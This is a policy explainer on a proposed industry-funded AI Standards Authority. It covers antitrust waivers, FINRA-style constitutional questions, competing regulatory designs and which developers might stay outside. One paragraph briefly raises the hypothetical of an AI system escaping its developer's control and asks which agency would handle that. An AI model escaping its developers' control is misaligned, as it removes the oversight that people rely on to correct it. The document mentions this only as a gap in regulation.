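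Most of the experts who answered the question from the Chamber, a business lobby group, opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, has said any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting. The Chamber chose its own panel, so the answers are informed opinions rather than a survey of the profession.

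The lawyer Evan Miller also thinks companies have more freedom than the argument over a waiver suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). But official guidance would not fully protect them, because it would only describe how federal agencies intended to use their own powers. A state or a private company could still sue.

The planned Standards Authority probably needs no waiver if it publishes tests, certifies auditors and lets each developer decide when to release a model. It would be at greater risk if members promised not to release models without its approval. A joint slowdown like the one Amodei wants would be riskier still without a law that required or permitted it.

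Thomas suggests that, as a temporary solution, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry towards national defence, to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust liability. Developers could then begin work while Congress considered a permanent exemption. This would meet the developers' legal concern, but it would worry critics who think the exemption is the companies' real aim.

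### Would the body be constitutional?

A voluntary body would face few constitutional objections because it would not use government power. Constitutional problems would arise if a law made developers join or let the body keep a model off the market.

The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, thinks a body like FINRA should not exist. Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that only properly appointed government officers may enforce federal law and write regulations. FINRA's staff do both without such appointments, so he considers FINRA, and any AI regulator that copied it, unconstitutional.

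This argument works only if courts see FINRA as exercising executive power in its own right. The trial judge in Alpine Securities' case did not, but Alpine plans to appeal. The foundation has also filed a brief in another case, *Kielczewski v. SEC*. A law that closely copied FINRA would therefore carry the same unsettled legal risk.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more open to private regulation. It accepts that private experts could test models and update standards faster than an agency, but thinks constitutional requirements would gradually remove that advantage. The more power a private body has over companies that did not agree to it, the more closely the government must supervise it. Each extra approval and appeal then makes the body slower and more like an ordinary agency.

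Cato sees this pattern in FINRA's history. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted government to keep a shotgun "behind the door" while the stock exchanges took the lead. Congress and the courts later gave the SEC a growing role. An AI body that could block a model worth billions of dollars would presumably attract similar government control.

Cato therefore proposes several specialised bodies. One that tested for cybersecurity risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one that tested for biological risks to the health department, while CAISI set common minimum standards. Private bodies would handle research, testing and routine audits. A government agency would make any decision to punish a developer or keep it out of the market, or would promptly review the decision before it took effect.

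Splitting the work among several bodies would make each one less powerful, but a general-purpose model might have to pass through several of them. Developers might also look for the most lenient one, as Cato acknowledges. It is also unclear who would be responsible for an AI system that escaped its developer's control, since no existing agency specialises in that. CAISI could take on the job, but that would make it much more than a coordinator.

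Thomas's plan is closer to Cato's than one would expect from their arguments. Like Cato, he would require government approval of every rule, allow appeals to the supervising agency and then to a federal court, and generally leave the most serious penalties to the agency. They mainly disagree about whether one private body should do all the testing and auditing.

Either version would need fast reviews. Robinson says developers measure the time between generations of models in weeks, so a model could be replaced before an appeal that lasted months was decided. Cato suggests fixed deadlines, along with rules on whether a developer may release a model with temporary safeguards while it appeals.

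### The charge of building a moat

Ferguson complained that developers are "moat digging" because they want both regulation, which would keep out new competitors, and an antitrust exemption. He was giving his personal opinion, but he is a vice chair of the White House's task force on AI.

Aidan Gomez of Cohere also says that a small group of companies with similar commercial interests should not write the rules under the protection of an antitrust waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for a waiver a ruse.

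Fees and paperwork alone would probably not keep out many frontier developers. Thomas argues that taking part would cost little compared with training a frontier model. Hassabis would also exempt start-ups and academic systems. Ferguson himself has said that the cost of building a competitive model seems to be falling.

The charge is more convincing about the power to decide who counts as a frontier developer. Thomas warns that developers would want to define membership to their own advantage, so he would leave the definition to the government supervisor. According to Li Jia, the Standards Authority would set its own benchmarks for which models need evaluation. Its founders could then subject a rival to their tests or declare it outside the frontier, whichever suited them. An independent board could reduce this danger, but the companies have not announced who would control the authority.

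### Why not an ordinary regulator?

Some critics accept an industry body as long as it does not replace public regulation. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, an article for the progressive Roosevelt Institute, Steele (2026) argues that such a body could be part of AI regulation but never all of it. He also warns against locking in a system that benefits a few large companies and their investors at the public's expense.

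The cases in finance and nuclear power support Steele's main point. The SEC's voluntary programme for investment banks failed, and INPO always worked alongside a regulator that could close a plant. A Standards Authority without government oversight would be closer to the investment banks' programme.

Law professor Kevin Frazier considers the case for private experts incomplete because industry self-regulation has repeatedly failed in similar ways and faces constitutional limits, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). The case he sets out is that private experts know more about AI than the government does, that ordinary regulation moves too slowly to keep up, and that other countries might trust an independent evaluator more than an American agency.

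Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a government agency the same advantages by funding it through industry fees, letting it act quickly and allowing it to pay market salaries. But he doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn $1 million, whereas it has often let private bodies regulate industries that need specialist knowledge. His case therefore rests on what Congress is likely to do, not on private bodies being better in principle.

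Amodei took the opposite view in a June essay, arguing for a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models. That would solve the problem of members leaving, but the government would still need to hire enough experts.

### Who would stay outside?

Meta is the clearest example of a large American developer that may not join. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Li Jia writes that the Standards Authority would probably leave Meta and many open-source developers out of its first evaluations, but might include them later if their models became capable enough.

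Meta could then benefit from any public trust the authority earned without helping to fund it. The other three companies are going ahead anyway, so Meta's refusal has not put that benefit at risk. Members would still share the political consequences if one of Meta's models caused an accident.

Companies that support one safety arrangement do not necessarily join the next. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI all welcomed Hassabis's proposal within a day, but of the three companies, only OpenAI is helping to plan the Standards Authority. In November OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, an international pledge that includes independent testing. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

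Chinese developers would be harder to bring in. Hassabis wants every frontier model to meet the same standards wherever it comes from, but TechCentral notes that he does not explain how an American body would compel companies such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI to join. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that security comes from broad access to AI, not from barriers. The Council on Foreign Relations expects even American allies to hesitate to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards.

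Thomas would not let foreign companies join, partly because their staff could not get security clearances for sensitive tests. Instead, a law would bar American cloud companies and resellers from offering a foreign model until it had passed the body's tests. This could control much of the business market, but would not stop a determined individual from using the model through a foreign website.

Open-weight models present a different problem, because their developers cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Thomas would have the government test these models at public expense and keep a register of those that passed. A business that wanted to offer one would have to declare, under threat of a penalty, that it had not altered the model to weaken its safeguards. People who run the model privately would be much harder to regulate.
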